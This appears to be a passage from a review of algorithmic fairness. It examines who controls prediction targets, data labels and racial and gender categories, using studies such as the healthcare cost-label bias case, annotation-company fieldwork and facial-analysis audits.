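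They also propose a way to measure whose interests a system serves, by working backwards from its decisions. Suppose a place in a care programme costs 10 units and would improve Ana's health by 5 units and Ben's by 2. A clinic that weighed costs against benefits would accept Ben only if it valued each unit of his health at more than 5, and would refuse Ana only if it valued each unit of hers at less than 2. Whatever its managers believe, a clinic that accepts Ben and refuses Ana is acting as though his health matters more than two and a half times as much as hers.

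If this diagnosis is right, other people should have a say over the objective and the data, which in the optimisation formula means control over $Y$ and much else. Kasy and Abebe also want auditors to estimate an algorithm's effect on inequality in the wider population. But their guide to such audits begins with choices about which outcomes matter and how to measure inequality, and somebody has to make those choices too. The bank can also reply, with good reason, that its self-interest sometimes protects borrowers. Liu and colleagues prove that a profit-maximising bank never lowers a group's average score if it is stricter than the borrower's own interests require. They think banks usually are this strict, because a default costs the bank the sum it lent, while a repaid loan earns only interest.

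### Fairness as a narrow substitute for justice

In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) thinks the whole debate about fair algorithms sets too low a standard. He co-wrote a textbook on fairness and machine learning, and describes the work as an exercise in disillusionment. He asks readers to imagine that ProPublica had found no racial disparity in COMPAS. Courts would still be jailing people for what they might do, based on scores that defendants find hard to understand or challenge.

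Narayanan's second example is hiring software. Vendors advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but as far as he knows, none has let independent auditors test whether its product works. When journalists digitally added a bookshelf to the background of a job applicant's video, one tool gave the applicant a much higher score. Employers use such tools mainly for low-paid jobs in shops and call centres. A metric that compares applicants within one system can't detect that the burden falls on low-paid workers, because better-paid applicants never go through the system. Narayanan calls fairness fixes in such cases "a bandage for a bandage", because the audit covers up software that already covers up a broken hiring process.

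He wants reformers to redesign the whole institution so that the people it decides about get explanations and can appeal, and its staff can use discretion. He also thinks some disputes belong in democratic politics. For example, in 2016, white residents were more than twice as likely as Black residents to live in areas where Amazon offered free same-day delivery. Amazon said it had chosen the areas based on cost and efficiency, but no metric can settle how far a company should make up for centuries of segregation.

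Part of the reply comes from Narayanan himself, who credits the fairness movement with pressing Facebook to change how it targets adverts and British police to change a risk tool. The organisations could make those changes because the complaint was narrow enough to act on. He also notes that redistribution is unpopular with the American public, so sending these disputes to democratic politics could leave minorities with less than a fairness rule would.

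### Unchecked power

Suppose a welfare office treats every claimant well. It chose its label after careful research and has never wrongly cut off a benefit. The office isn't acting paternalistically or selfishly, but philosophers in the civic republican tradition would still call the claimants unfree, because the director could replace the label tomorrow and claimants would have no right to an explanation or an appeal.

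They call this domination, meaning that someone has the power to interfere with you and nothing forces that person to take your interests into account. Philip Pettit, the best-known modern defender of the idea, argues that a slave with a kind master is still dominated, because the kindness depends on the master's will. *Rethinking Fairness* (Weinberg, 2022), a survey of critiques of the field, uses the word more broadly, for practices such as surveillance and racial discrimination that leave power unequal.

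In the republican sense, a borrower with only one bank is more dominated than a borrower who can choose among ten independent banks, even if the one bank is just as generous. If all ten banks rely on the same credit score, the borrower loses much of the protection that choice provides. A welfare claimant usually has no other office to go to, and so lacks that protection.

The republican remedy is a check that the institution can't ignore, such as a court that can overturn its decisions or a regulator that can suspend its model. A complaints form that nobody has to answer isn't enough. Skirpan and Gorelick (2017) propose something similar in *The Authority of "Fair" in Machine Learning*. They hold that a system can be fair only if its makers justify their idea of fairness for the setting and give affected people a way to assent or dissent.

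The institution can reply that a regulator or citizens' panel might dominate people too, and would need checks of its own. Checks also cost money. As Narayanan observes, appeals need human staff, and organisations often automate to employ fewer people. A welfare office might have to choose between a better appeals process and higher benefits. Many claimants would reasonably prefer the higher benefits, particularly if the office had always treated them well.

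### Deciding not to build the system

Sometimes the remedy is not to build the system. Skirpan and Gorelick complain that researchers ask whether a method or its results are fair but rarely whether it is fair to make the system at all. They note that Facebook classified teenagers by whether they felt "insecure" or "worthless". Making the classification equally accurate for boys and girls would not satisfy anyone who thought Facebook should not be classifying teenagers this way at all.

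The argument for refusal is easiest to make when a tool doesn't work, as seems likely for many of the hiring products Narayanan discusses. It can also apply to tools that predict fairly well. Narayanan describes research by Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson, who asked people to choose between being the victim of a crime and spending time in jail. They concluded from the answers that even a short time in jail does so much harm that courts should detain only people who pose an extremely high risk of serious crime. They found that no existing tool can identify such people.

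But if a court rejects the tool, its judges will still decide whom to detain. Narayanan also cites a simulation in which an algorithm could reduce jailing by up to 41.9% compared with judges' decisions, with no increase in crime. A court that rejected such an algorithm and changed nothing else might jail people who could safely have gone home. Refusal therefore makes most sense when the institution also gives up the practice, or when dropping the tool would harm no one, as with a hiring test that gives applicants higher scores when a bookshelf is in view.

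## Who chooses the labels

A hospital that does go ahead with a prediction tool has to choose what the tool will predict. The invented clinic's use of cost to stand for illness is based on a real tool that a company sold to health systems across the United States. Other systems have no billing records to learn from. A company that wants software to recognise damaged cars or abusive comments has to pay annotators to say which cars are damaged and which comments are abusive. Power over labels is therefore shared between whoever chooses the outcome and whoever decides the right answer for each example.

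### Medical cost as a stand-in for illness

Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a commercial algorithm that helps choose patients for these programmes. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. The researchers worked with a large academic hospital and could see the algorithm's inputs, scores and objective, and the patients' later outcomes. Outsiders rarely have access to all of these. The sample covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white insured patients from 2013 to 2015.

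The hospital automatically put forward anyone whose score was in the top 3%. The algorithm didn't use race, but at that threshold Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

The gap comes from the label the algorithm predicted, which was a patient's total medical costs for the coming year. Care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the lower spending, including difficulty getting to appointments, discrimination by doctors, and mistrust of the health system.

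They then trained three models on the hospital's data, changing only the label and leaving race out each time. The table describes the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

| Label | Their share of all costs | Their share of all active chronic illnesses | Black patients among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
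| Active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The three models differ by only a few percentage points in how much cost or illness they capture, but the share of Black patients nearly doubles. Obermeyer and colleagues think a developer could justify any of these labels as a measure of who would benefit from the programme.

The study is best known for a larger estimate, that removing the bias would raise the share of Black patients among those put forward automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%. That figure comes from a simulation that replaced healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which are not available to any model in advance. The 26.7% in the table is a better guide to what a hospital could achieve by changing the label alone.

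Doctors had a chance to correct the algorithm, because they reviewed patients above the 55th percentile and could see their records. The patients who enrolled were 19.2% Black. Picking the same number at random within each band of scores would have given 18.3%, and picking those with the worst predicted health would have given 29.2%. The doctors' decisions therefore did little to make up for the label.

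When the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on its own data from about 3.7 million patients. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than white patients with the same scores. A new label that combined health with cost cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. The researchers and the manufacturer began working on a version for future release.

This case gives some support to both sides on institutional control. The manufacturer had followed normal industry practice, and it responded quickly once it saw the evidence. But it was marketing the product as a way to find people with complex health needs, and it took outsiders with separate data on illness to show that the product missed many of them. Experts also chose the replacement label, which has its own problems. An illness enters the records only if a doctor diagnoses it, and Black patients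 had fewer outpatient visits (4.31 a year, against 4.94), so a count of diagnoses may still understate how ill they are.

### How a biased label passes a fairness test

The original algorithm does well on a common fairness test called calibration, which asks whether people with the same score go on to have the same average outcome, whatever their group. If $R$ is the score and $Y$ the label, the test is

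$$E[Y\mid R=r,\text{Black}]=E[Y\mid R=r,\text{white}].$$

With cost as $Y$, the two sides are close. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, care in the following year cost $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients.

A simplified model shows why passing this test produces a gap in illness. Suppose that each chronic illness adds $k$ dollars to a patient's yearly cost, and that Black patients cost $\delta$ dollars less than white patients who are equally ill. Let $H$ be the number of illnesses. If average costs are equal at a given score, then

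$$k\,E[H\mid r,\text{Black}]-\delta=k\,E[H\mid r,\text{white}],$$

and so

$$E[H\mid r,\text{Black}]-E[H\mid r,\text{white}]=\frac{\delta}{k}.$$

If $\delta$ is $1,801, as the researchers measured, and $k$ is an invented $2,000, Black patients have 0.9 more illnesses than white patients with the same score. A better model of cost won't close this gap, because $\delta$ and $k$ describe the health system, not the model.

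Comparing selection rates wouldn't have exposed the problem either. If the patients in the table had the same racial mix as the whole sample, the model trained on total cost selected about 3.5% of Black patients and 2.9% of white patients, while the model trained on illness selected about 6.7% and 2.5%. An auditor looking for equal rates would prefer the cost model. It would pass the four-fifths test from American employment guidelines, which the illness model would fail badly.

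The illness model selects more Black patients because Black patients at this hospital were sicker, with an average of 1.90 active illnesses compared with 1.20. As Mitchell and colleagues noted, errors in the label can't distort selection rates. However, selection rates also don't measure who needs the care.

### The same patients under different targets

Researchers often use the word "target" for the outcome a model predicts, and most institutions have more than one to choose from. An employer hiring salespeople could predict their sales or how well they'll work with colleagues, and a lender that predicts default has to decide how many months of missed payments count as default. In *Multi-Target Multiplicity*, Watson-Daniels, Barocas and colleagues (2023) developed a way to measure how much such choices matter when places are limited.

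They tested it on a public, partly synthetic version of the hospital data, using the same three labels. The share of Black patients in the top 3% varied by more than 10 percentage points between targets. For most of the outcomes they compared, the selected patients' share of cost or illness varied by less than 5 points. The work adds a method for studying mixtures of targets, but it doesn't independently confirm the earlier study, since the data are modeled on the same hospital's records.

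For each patient $x$, the method combines the predictions for $K$ targets into one score,

$$s(x)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\alpha_k\,\hat y_k(x),$$

where $\hat y_k(x)$ is the prediction for target $k$ on a common scale, and the weights $\alpha_k$ add up to 1. Some agencies already do something like this. Allegheny County, which uses the child abuse risk score discussed earlier, has a housing tool that adds together a homeless person's predicted chances of inpatient mental health care, a jail booking, and four or more emergency room visits within a year. A simple sum gives each prediction the same weight, and somebody had to decide that.

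Watson-Daniels and colleagues searched for the weights that would select the most Black patients. The search put 95% of the weight on chronic illnesses, 5% on total cost and none on avoidable cost, so the result was close to using illness alone. In these data, the choice of what to predict could change decisions for more patients than the choice of model. Changing the weights could alter the decision for nearly 5% of patients, while switching between almost equally accurate models of a single target affected only about 1% to 2%, depending on the target.

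If the programme takes the top 10% of patients, more than half of those it selects are the same whatever the weights. A hospital could publish the plausible labels, show who would gain and lose under each, and ask a panel of patients to discuss the cases that depend on the choice. The panel would then see the consequences of its decision, unlike the participants in Luo and colleagues' study of credit ratings.

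That seems the most practical remedy for a bad choice of outcome, but it leaves the institution some power. Someone still draws up the list of labels, and the hospital's three came from data it already recorded. A patient who cared most about being able to cook and wash at home couldn't vote for that as a label if nobody had collected the data. The program that finds the weights selecting the most Black patients can also find the weights selecting the fewest. A company could conceal such a search by publishing only its final formula, with a list of targets that look reasonable.

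### Turning many answers into one

Annotators often disagree about labels. The dataset records a single answer, which computer scientists call the "ground truth", and a client can reduce disagreement at several stages before that answer is recorded.

Who chooses the labels depends first on how workers are recruited. In *Whose Ground Truth?* (2021), a short survey of earlier research, Remi Denton and four colleagues observe that clients tend to choose crowdworkers by quality scores rather than relevant knowledge or experience. *The Problems with Proxies* (2024) likewise criticises clients for relying on improvised qualification tests and unexamined assumptions about who the workers are and what they can do.

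*Position* (2026), which argues that people construct every ground truth, describes how guidelines produce agreement among annotators by defining each label and when to use it. Clear guidelines also help workers, because a client can refuse to pay for work it considers wrong. Denton and colleagues cite a survey in which 94% of crowdworkers reported having had work rejected or gone unpaid, and note that clients keep the rights to data they reject. Workers therefore have good reason to give the answer the client seems to want.

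Finally, the client may ask several people about each example and keep the majority's answer. Suppose that 30% of the available annotators would call a certain comment offensive, and that the client asks $n$ of them, chosen at random, where $n$ is odd. The probability that the comment gets the label "offensive" is

$$\sum_{j>n/2}\binom{n}{j}\,0.3^{\,j}\,0.7^{\,n-j}.$$

| Annotators asked | Chance of the label "offensive" |
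|---|---|
| 1 | 30% |
| 3 | 22% |
| 5 | 16% |
| 11 | 8% |

Suppose 30% of annotators would label a comment differently from the other 70%, and the client uses the majority vote. If the 30% are careless, hiring more annotators helps, because their mistakes are more likely to be outvoted. But if they recognise an insult that the others miss, hiring more annotators makes the vote more likely to discard their knowledge. Denton and colleagues give an example of where this could happen. Among people who have experienced abuse online, women are more likely than men to identify it as abuse.

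### Who has the final say over annotators

Miceli, Schuessler and Yang (2020), in *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*, think biased labels depend on how annotation companies work and not mainly on annotators' own biases, so a client could not fix them just by hiring different people. In 2019 they spent several weeks at two of these companies, one in Buenos Aires with about 200 data workers and one in Sofia that relied on around 60 freelancers, all refugees and migrants from the Middle East. They also interviewed managers at larger annotation companies and staff at a computer vision company in Berlin, for a total of 24 interviews.

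Managers at two annotation companies, one in Buenos Aires and one in Sofia, defined quality as doing what the client expected. An annotator in Buenos Aires who was unsure about a label asked a reviewer, and the question could then go up through a team leader and the quality department to the client. When workers in Sofia interpreted pictures of damaged cars differently, a manager called them into the office to bring their answers into line. One reviewer in Buenos Aires recalled being certain of her interpretation until the client rejected it, when she concluded that she had been wrong.

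In one trial project, the Buenos Aires team had to count and classify the vehicles in footage from a petrol station, but the client gave no categories. Team members argued about whether an SUV was a car and whether an ambulance needed its own category. They were free to decide, but the client still influenced the labels because they tried to guess what the client would value. They did this partly because the company hoped to win a contract.

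Miceli and colleagues conclude that research has focused too much on annotators' personal biases and too little on the power of those who pay them. Their fieldwork shows convincingly how that power operates, but it can't measure whether power matters more than bias. They deliberately chose companies with traditional management, where they expected to find a clear hierarchy. To compare the two effects directly, researchers could give different groups of workers the same instructions, then give similar workers different instructions, and count how many labels changed each time.

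Later work makes it less likely that the pattern was specific to the companies they chose. In *The Data-Production Dispositif*, Miceli and Posada (2022) studied three online platforms used by workers in Venezuela and a company in Argentina. They analysed 210 instruction documents and interviewed 41 data workers, six managers and eight people who commission such work. Platforms have fewer visible bosses, but clients still imposed their ways of classifying things through the instructions. Workers who depended on the income had little choice but to follow those instructions.

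Scheuerman, Woodruff and Brubaker (2025), in *How Data Workers Shape Datasets*, emphasise the workers' role more. They interviewed and observed freelancers and employees of outsourcing companies who collected and labelled images involving human identity, such as demographic categories and items of clothing. Clients often expected these workers to be quick and objective, almost like computers. The researchers found that workers' own positions shaped the images they collected and the labels they chose. When the client's instructions didn't address this influence, the datasets could include unintended social biases.

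The two sets of findings are more compatible than they first appear, because clients control whatever their instructions cover and workers have to use their own judgement for the rest. Suppose a client asks for pictures of people in "formal clothes" without further detail. One worker might send only suits and ties, while another includes saris and agbadas, the wide-sleeved robes that many Nigerian men wear on formal occasions. The client can impose its own view by rejecting the robes, but if it never notices the difference, the workers' views remain in the dataset.

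Scheuerman and colleagues also trace the gap between workers and clients to a wider network of people, each with their own position. They propose that data work acknowledge those positions instead of trying to remove them completely. Interviews and observation are a good way to learn how a person's background enters a decision, but not how often it changes a label. In both accounts, the client is best placed to prevent the problem because it can state what it wants and ask workers where its categories don't fit.

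### When disagreement is a mistake

A client can reply that some questions have a right answer. If nine annotators see a face in a photograph and the tenth clicks the wrong button, keeping the tenth answer only preserves an error. Denton and colleagues accept that some tasks are like this, and add that even on a subjective question, a client may have good reason to exclude annotators' own views. For example, a website that wants to enforce its published rules on abuse needs labels that apply those rules rather than each worker's idea of what is offensive.

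The reply is correct for many tasks, and it would be a waste of money to record the social background of everyone who draws boxes around cars. But a right answer often depends on an earlier decision. Once the petrol station team had given SUVs their own category, anyone who counted one as a car made a mistake, but the team couldn't have learned from the footage whether to separate the two. Facts can also be less settled than they look. Denton and colleagues cite research in which the labelling of medical texts varied surprisingly with annotators' backgrounds and experience.

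The pattern of disagreement can help separate mistakes from differences in viewpoint. Careless errors should be scattered across annotators, and a careless annotator who sees the same example twice may answer differently. A real difference in viewpoint should recur, often among people who have something in common. The test is imperfect, because people who share a first language might all misread the same English instruction. A client that finds such a pattern should ask the annotators to explain their answers before deciding that they are wrong.

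### Keeping every annotator's label

Disagreement among annotators can't be examined if the client keeps only the majority's answer. Denton and colleagues therefore recommend that dataset makers consider releasing each annotator's response alongside the final label, and checking whether annotators from different social groups disagree. They also suggest considering which communities a system will affect most when choosing annotators. In one study they cite, including feminist and antiracist activists among the annotators of hate speech produced better aligned models.

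If a dataset kept each annotator's label separate, its users could see, for example, that 30% of annotators objected to a comment, and decide whether that is enough to act on. But a website still has to leave the comment up or take it down, so somebody must turn the labels into a decision. Keeping them separate passes that choice from the dataset's makers to its users, who may know more about the setting but may have no more contact with the people affected.

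Denton and colleagues suggest protecting annotators' privacy by publishing their social make-up only as overall statistics. But an outsider would then know how each anonymous annotator answered and what proportion were women, without knowing whether the women had answered differently. Dataset makers could run that comparison themselves and publish the result, though others would have to trust them.

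Miceli and colleagues want the documentation to cover the client as well. It would record whose product the labels serve, who designed the categories, who resolved disagreements and who decided that a label was correct. For the petrol station footage, such a record would show that the team chose its categories by guessing what a client wanted. That would help a later user more than the annotators' ages and nationalities.

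### Language models as annotators

A client can now give its instructions to a language model instead of a group of workers. The client writes a prompt, reads a sample of the labels, and rewrites the prompt until it likes the results. This gives it even more control than it had over the workers in Buenos Aires, who could ask whether an SUV was a car. The client can prompt a model to flag such unclear cases too, but the model has no experience of being refused a loan or harassed online to draw on.

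The company that built the model also has some control over the labels. Developers pay people to judge a model's responses and use those judgements to train it to behave as intended, a process known as alignment. A client that uses the finished model to label insults is partly relying on people hired and instructed by another company. Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026) object that alignment often treats these annotators as interchangeable. They invited 30 crowdworkers to reflect on how their social position affected their judgements, and interviewed five of them afterwards.

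Repeated answers from one model are therefore a poor replacement for answers from different people. A client who asks the same model eleven times and takes the majority answer will remove some random errors, but won't learn whether people from another background would have disagreed, because all eleven answers come from the same training.

Software can also influence labels without assigning any. *The Consensus Trap* (2026) counts automated filtering among the choices that shape ground truth before a person sees an example. If a filter discards comments in a dialect it handles badly, no annotator can object, and keeping each annotator's labels separate won't recover the comments.

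Cheap labelling could still help people outside the institution. A patients' group could write its own definition of serious illness, have a model apply it to thousands of medical notes, and show how many places in a programme would go to different patients. The group would need access to the notes and doctors to check a sample of the labels. Obermeyer and colleagues could compare labels only because a hospital had let them use its records.

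## Who defines the protected categories

Because the hospital had recorded its patients' race, Obermeyer and colleagues could show that a cost label disadvantaged Black patients. Somebody had to draw up the list of races, somebody had to assign each patient to one, and somebody had to decide that the hospital could keep the record. These are often different people, and any of them can cause an audit to go wrong.

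The data behind the COMPAS dispute came from the sheriff's office in Broward County, Florida, which classed defendants as Black, White, Hispanic, Asian, Native American or Other. In *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness*, Hanna, Denton and colleagues (2020) point out that this list resembles the US census's but counts Hispanic as a race and leaves out Pacific Islanders. They asked Jeff Larson of ProPublica how the county had decided each defendant's race, and he didn't know. American police forces record race by asking people, copying other state records or judging by appearance, so records in the same jurisdiction can list different races for the same person.

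### Drawing up the list

Most American institutions take their racial categories from the federal government, which has changed them several times. In 1960 the census began asking people to state their own race instead of having an interviewer decide. Hanna and colleagues link the change to pressure from the civil rights movement and to evidence that earlier censuses had missed many non-white people. A 1977 directive set five groups for federal statistics, and companies and schools adopted them. A 1997 revision let people choose more than one race. In 2024 the government added a category for people of Middle Eastern or North African descent, whom it had counted as white. An audit that used the older list could not have found discrimination against Lebanese Americans, because it would have counted them in the white comparison group.

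People can campaign to change a census, but they have much less influence over the makers of the databases used to train and test facial analysis software. In *How We've Taught Algorithms to See Identity*, Scheuerman, Wade and colleagues (2020) examined the 92 image databases mentioned and documented in 277 papers on facial analysis from 2014 to 2019. Of these, 34 gave no information about race or gender, and 25 gave only overall figures, such as the percentage of women. In the other 33, every image had a gender label, and in 15 of those, every image also had a race label.

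| | Race | Gender |
|---|---|---|
| Databases that labelled every image | 15 | 33 |
| Gave a source for their categories | 3 | 2 |
| Explained how they assigned people to categories | 6 | 4 |

The sources that makers did give for their categories varied a good deal. The Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, a set of politicians' portraits, replaced race with a dermatologist's scale of skin types because its makers considered racial labels unstable. It kept "male" and "female" because the systems it tested used them. IBM's Diversity in Faces took its measurements of skulls and faces from earlier research. A database of American adults took its racial categories from surveys of Mechanical Turk workers.

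Other lists are hard to explain. One database had two races, "Caucasian" and "Moroccan". Another labelled faces as "male" or "attractive woman", with no label for other women. The makers of Microsoft's MS-Celeb-1M wrote that "Caucasian", "Mongoloid" and "Negroid" covered all the major races in the world. Scheuerman and colleagues found no consistent scheme for race, while gender was almost always binary. Their standard for what counted as a source was undemanding, since they accepted a maker's claim to expertise as well as a formal citation.

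The documents don't show who chose these categories or why. In *Products of Positionality*, Scheuerman and Brubaker (2024) interviewed people who develop computer vision at technology companies. They found that these workers build their own perspectives on identity into products, and that gaps in those perspectives can cause unforeseen problems. The workers' employers and working conditions also influence how they think about identity. So hiring a more varied team may help, but a team with a week to ship a product will probably still reuse an existing list of categories.

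Fairness researchers also reuse lists of protected categories. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarizes an analysis of 60 papers on race and fairness from the FAccT conference between 2018 and 2020. According to the summary, legal categories remained influential, but the values of computer science were changing how researchers classified people by race.

Scheuerman, Pape and Hanna go further in *Auto-essentialization* (2021), arguing that software that classifies gender from faces continues a colonial practice. In their account, European rulers imposed two fixed genders on societies that had other arrangements and treated white faces as the standard for both. This history is a good reason to doubt that the two categories are simply natural, but finding out how often a particular product misclassifies people requires testing it.

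### Race as a social relation

Hanna and colleagues argue that race is a relation between people that institutions create and maintain, although spreadsheets record it as a fixed attribute, like a date of birth. Being a tenant is a simpler example. People are tenants because of landlords and property law, not because of anything about their bodies, and they can still be evicted. In the same way, race exists because censuses, courts, employers and neighbours have sorted people and treated them accordingly, and its effects are real.

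People's recorded race can change with their circumstances. Hanna and colleagues cite research by Aliya Saperstein and Andrew Penner, who found that Americans whose social position improves may be more likely to "lighten" themselves in surveys, while those who lose a job or go to prison may "darken" themselves. If a court asks about race after a defendant has been in jail, the jail term may have influenced the answer, which an auditor of the court would then use to test whether jail terms were fair.

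On their view, an auditor would start by asking whether a racial comparison is needed. Hanna and colleagues cite a study of 13 American jurisdictions with predictive policing systems. In nine of them, the systems took in data from periods when the police were under investigation for corrupt, racially biased or otherwise illegal practices. An auditor can see that problem without comparing error rates.

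If a comparison is needed, the auditor would choose a measure of race that suits the kind of harm, explain the choice, and collect more than one measure if possible. The auditor would then look for the cause of any gap in the results. At the invented clinic, for example, an auditor would still ask why ill people in group B get less treatment, even after both groups had equal selection rates. Hanna and colleagues object that fairness metrics treat groups as interchangeable, so that a gap between any two groups means the same thing whatever their history. They also want auditors to begin with the injustices that the affected groups describe.

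Sebastian Benthall and Bruce Haynes, who share much of this criticism, proposed replacing racial categories with groups that an algorithm finds in data on segregation. Hanna and colleagues reject the idea. They argue that people would still discriminate by race, whatever the auditors measured, and that groups based on where people live might make little sense in a study of courts or hiring. They also argue that people would interpret the new groups as races, as customers of genetic ancestry tests do with their results.

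An auditor could object that race, if treated as a relation, can't be recorded in a single column of data. Hanna and colleagues partly accept this, since they support reporting results by race to describe how a system treats people. They don't carry out an audit to show that their approach would lead to a different conclusion. In survey research they cite, however, Junia Howell and Michael Emerson compared five ways of measuring race and found that each gave a different picture of American inequality. The best predictor of differences in income, housing and health was an ordinary measure in which people placed themselves in one of five groups.

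### Reading gender from a face

Once a list of categories exists, someone has to assign people to them. Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker tested how well commercial software classified people by gender in *How Computers See Gender* (2019). They collected 2,450 clear Instagram photos of single faces, 350 for each of seven gender hashtags that people had put on their own posts. They ran the photos through services from Amazon, Clarifai, IBM and Microsoft.

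| Hashtag | Least accurate service | Most accurate service | Average of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| #woman | 95.1% | 100% | 98.3% |
| #man | 95.4% | 99.4% | 97.6% |
| #transwoman | 77.4% | 94.3% | 87.3% |
| #transman | 61.7% | 76.0% | 70.5% |
| #agender, #genderqueer, #nonbinary | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Every service scored zero on photos of non-binary people because it could answer only "male" or "female", and better training wouldn't have changed that. Accuracy was also low for trans men, but in their case the correct label was available and the software often didn't choose it. Scheuerman and colleagues suspect that the training images showed a narrow range of men.

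People who tag a photo #transman may not look like trans men in general. Some may be documenting an early stage of transition, for instance. The percentages are therefore a poor estimate of accuracy for all trans people. Still, the services failed far more often on these photos than on those tagged #man.

These results are now historical, since IBM has left the facial recognition business and Microsoft has withdrawn its gender classifier. Owens, Freiburger and colleagues ran a newer test for *Face the Facts* (2024), trying four systems between December 2022 and May 2023 on 1,492 photos from psychology research in which people had stated their own race and gender. Amazon's Rekognition was right 98.4% of the time, Kairos 96.3%, Face++ 93.2%, and the free software DeepFace 72.5%.

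All four systems misclassified Black women more often than any other group. Kairos classified 164 of 180 Black women correctly (91%) and 145 of 151 Black men (96%). DeepFace labelled only about one Black woman in five as a woman. This supports the finding of *Gender Shades*, a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, that such software did worst on women with darker skin. The photos were labelled only "woman" or "man", so the test can't show whether the gap for trans people has narrowed.

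Owens and colleagues also studied how people react to such results. They made average portraits of the faces that Kairos got right and of those it got wrong. Each participant saw the portraits and the numbers, presented as results from two different companies' systems, and rated how biased each system was. Among 223 Black participants, the portraits made the system seem more biased than the numbers did. In a mostly white sample of 228, the difference was not statistically significant. An institution that consults the public about a fairness audit could therefore get a different response from the people most affected depending on how it presents the same errors.

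Better accuracy wouldn't satisfy everyone. In a 2018 study described on University of Colorado Boulder's *Identity + Algorithms* page, Scheuerman and two colleagues interviewed 13 transgender people about software of this kind. The participants were overwhelmingly negative about it and questioned whether any system could recognise something as subjective as gender. They also worried about privacy and the harm of being misgendered.

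### Datasets that disagree about race

In *One Label, One Billion Faces*, Khan and Fu (2021) tested whether racial labels such as "White" mean the same thing across four datasets that researchers use to check facial software for bias. All four sort faces into Black, White, Asian and South Asian. Khan and Fu trained one classifier on each dataset, so that it learned how that dataset's annotators assigned race, and then tried each classifier on the other three datasets.

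| Classifier trained on | Accuracy on its own dataset | Average accuracy on the other three |
|---|---|---|
| BFW | 90.3% | 72.2% |
| FairFace | 85.7% | 81.0% |
| LAOFIW | 80.9% | 76.5% |
| RFW | 93.0% | 80.8% |

To check whether the drop occurred because each classifier had never seen faces like those in the other datasets, Khan and Fu split each dataset into thirds and trained a classifier on each third. In every dataset except LAOFIW, the three classifiers agreed with one another more than classifiers from different datasets did, even though each had learned from far fewer faces. Khan and Fu conclude that the datasets follow conflicting rules. They are probably right, though the datasets' photos also came from different sources, which could account for some of the disagreement.

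They measured agreement with a statistic called Fleiss' kappa,

$$\kappa=\frac{P_o-P_e}{1-P_e},$$

where $P_o$ is how often classifiers agree and $P_e$ is how often they would agree by chance. If they agreed 85% of the time and chance alone would produce 25%, kappa would be 0.8. On average, kappa was 0.78 for faces labelled Black, 0.73 for Asian, 0.65 for South Asian and 0.62 for White.

High agreement isn't necessarily good. Khan and Fu also collected 27 to 49 faces from each of eight ethnic groups. The classifiers agreed almost perfectly about Koreans (0.96) and Icelanders (0.94) and strongly about Gambians (0.89). They agreed much less about Ethiopians (0.58), Sardinians (0.49), Filipinos (0.47) and the Baloch (0.35), who live mainly in Pakistan, Iran and Afghanistan. Khan and Fu suspect that the classifiers agree about who is Black partly because the datasets contain a narrow range of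 Black faces. If they are right, a company could test its software on two of these datasets, find equal accuracy for Black and white faces both times, and still have a product that works badly for Ethiopians.

### Asking people or judging by appearance

People's own answers are often the best record of their identity, but discrimination frequently depends on what somebody else sees. A security guard who follows Black customers around a shop doesn't ask how they describe themselves. Hanna and colleagues adapt a table by the sociologist Wendy Roth that matches ways of measuring race to the outcomes they suit. These are the main ones, with new examples:

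| Measure | How to collect it | When it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Identity in a person's own words | An open question | How people vote or form communities |
| Choice from a fixed list | A form, such as a census | Rates of disease across a population |
| Race as others see it | An observer records a first impression | Police stops |
| Race as others judge it after contact | An interviewer records it after a conversation | A landlord who reacts to an accent or surname |
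| Race a person thinks others see | "What race do most people think you are?" | Whether people feel they face discrimination |
| Physical appearance | A scale of skin colour, for example | Errors by a face recognition camera |

The choice can change the size of the gap an auditor finds. Suppose 100 people who identify as Latino apply for loans in person. The loan officers take 60 of them to be Latino and refuse half, and take the other 40 to be white and refuse 20%, the same rate as for applicants who identify as white. In total they refuse 38. An auditor who used self-identification would find a gap of 18 percentage points, while one who used the officers' impressions would find a gap of 30. A regulator investigating the officers needs the larger figure, because it measures how they treat people they believe to be Latino. The smaller figure measures what Latino applicants lose as a group.

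A lender that works entirely online never sees its applicants, but its model may still disadvantage Latino people through their wages, neighbourhoods or family wealth. An observer's opinion of their faces would be irrelevant, so self-identification is the better measure. It is also better when the purpose is to respect people's own account of themselves, as when a hospital decides how to address a patient.

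Owens and colleagues prefer self-reported race and gender even for facial software, to be sure that any harm they find falls on actual members of the group. The makers of the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark preferred skin type, because a camera responds to light and not to identity. An audit that records both can show which groups suffer the errors and suggest why. Hanna and colleagues support measuring appearance where it fits, but warn against equating it with race. They also note the history of pseudosciences that claimed to read character from skulls and faces.

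Guessing people's groups has another cost. Suppose two groups are the same size, with approval rates $p_A$ and $p_B$, and that an institution records the wrong group for a share $e$ of the people in each, regardless of whether it approved them. The approval rate for people recorded as A is then $(1-e)p_A+e\,p_B$, and for those recorded as B it is $(1-e)p_B+e\,p_A$. The measured gap is the difference,

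$$(1-2e)(p_A-p_B).$$

If the real gap is 20 percentage points, misclassifying 10% of people reduces the measured gap to 16 points, and misclassifying 30% reduces it to 8. An institution that guesses people's categories badly therefore looks fairer than it is. But if the errors are related to the decisions, as when people's recorded race changes after prison, the measured gap could be too large or too small.

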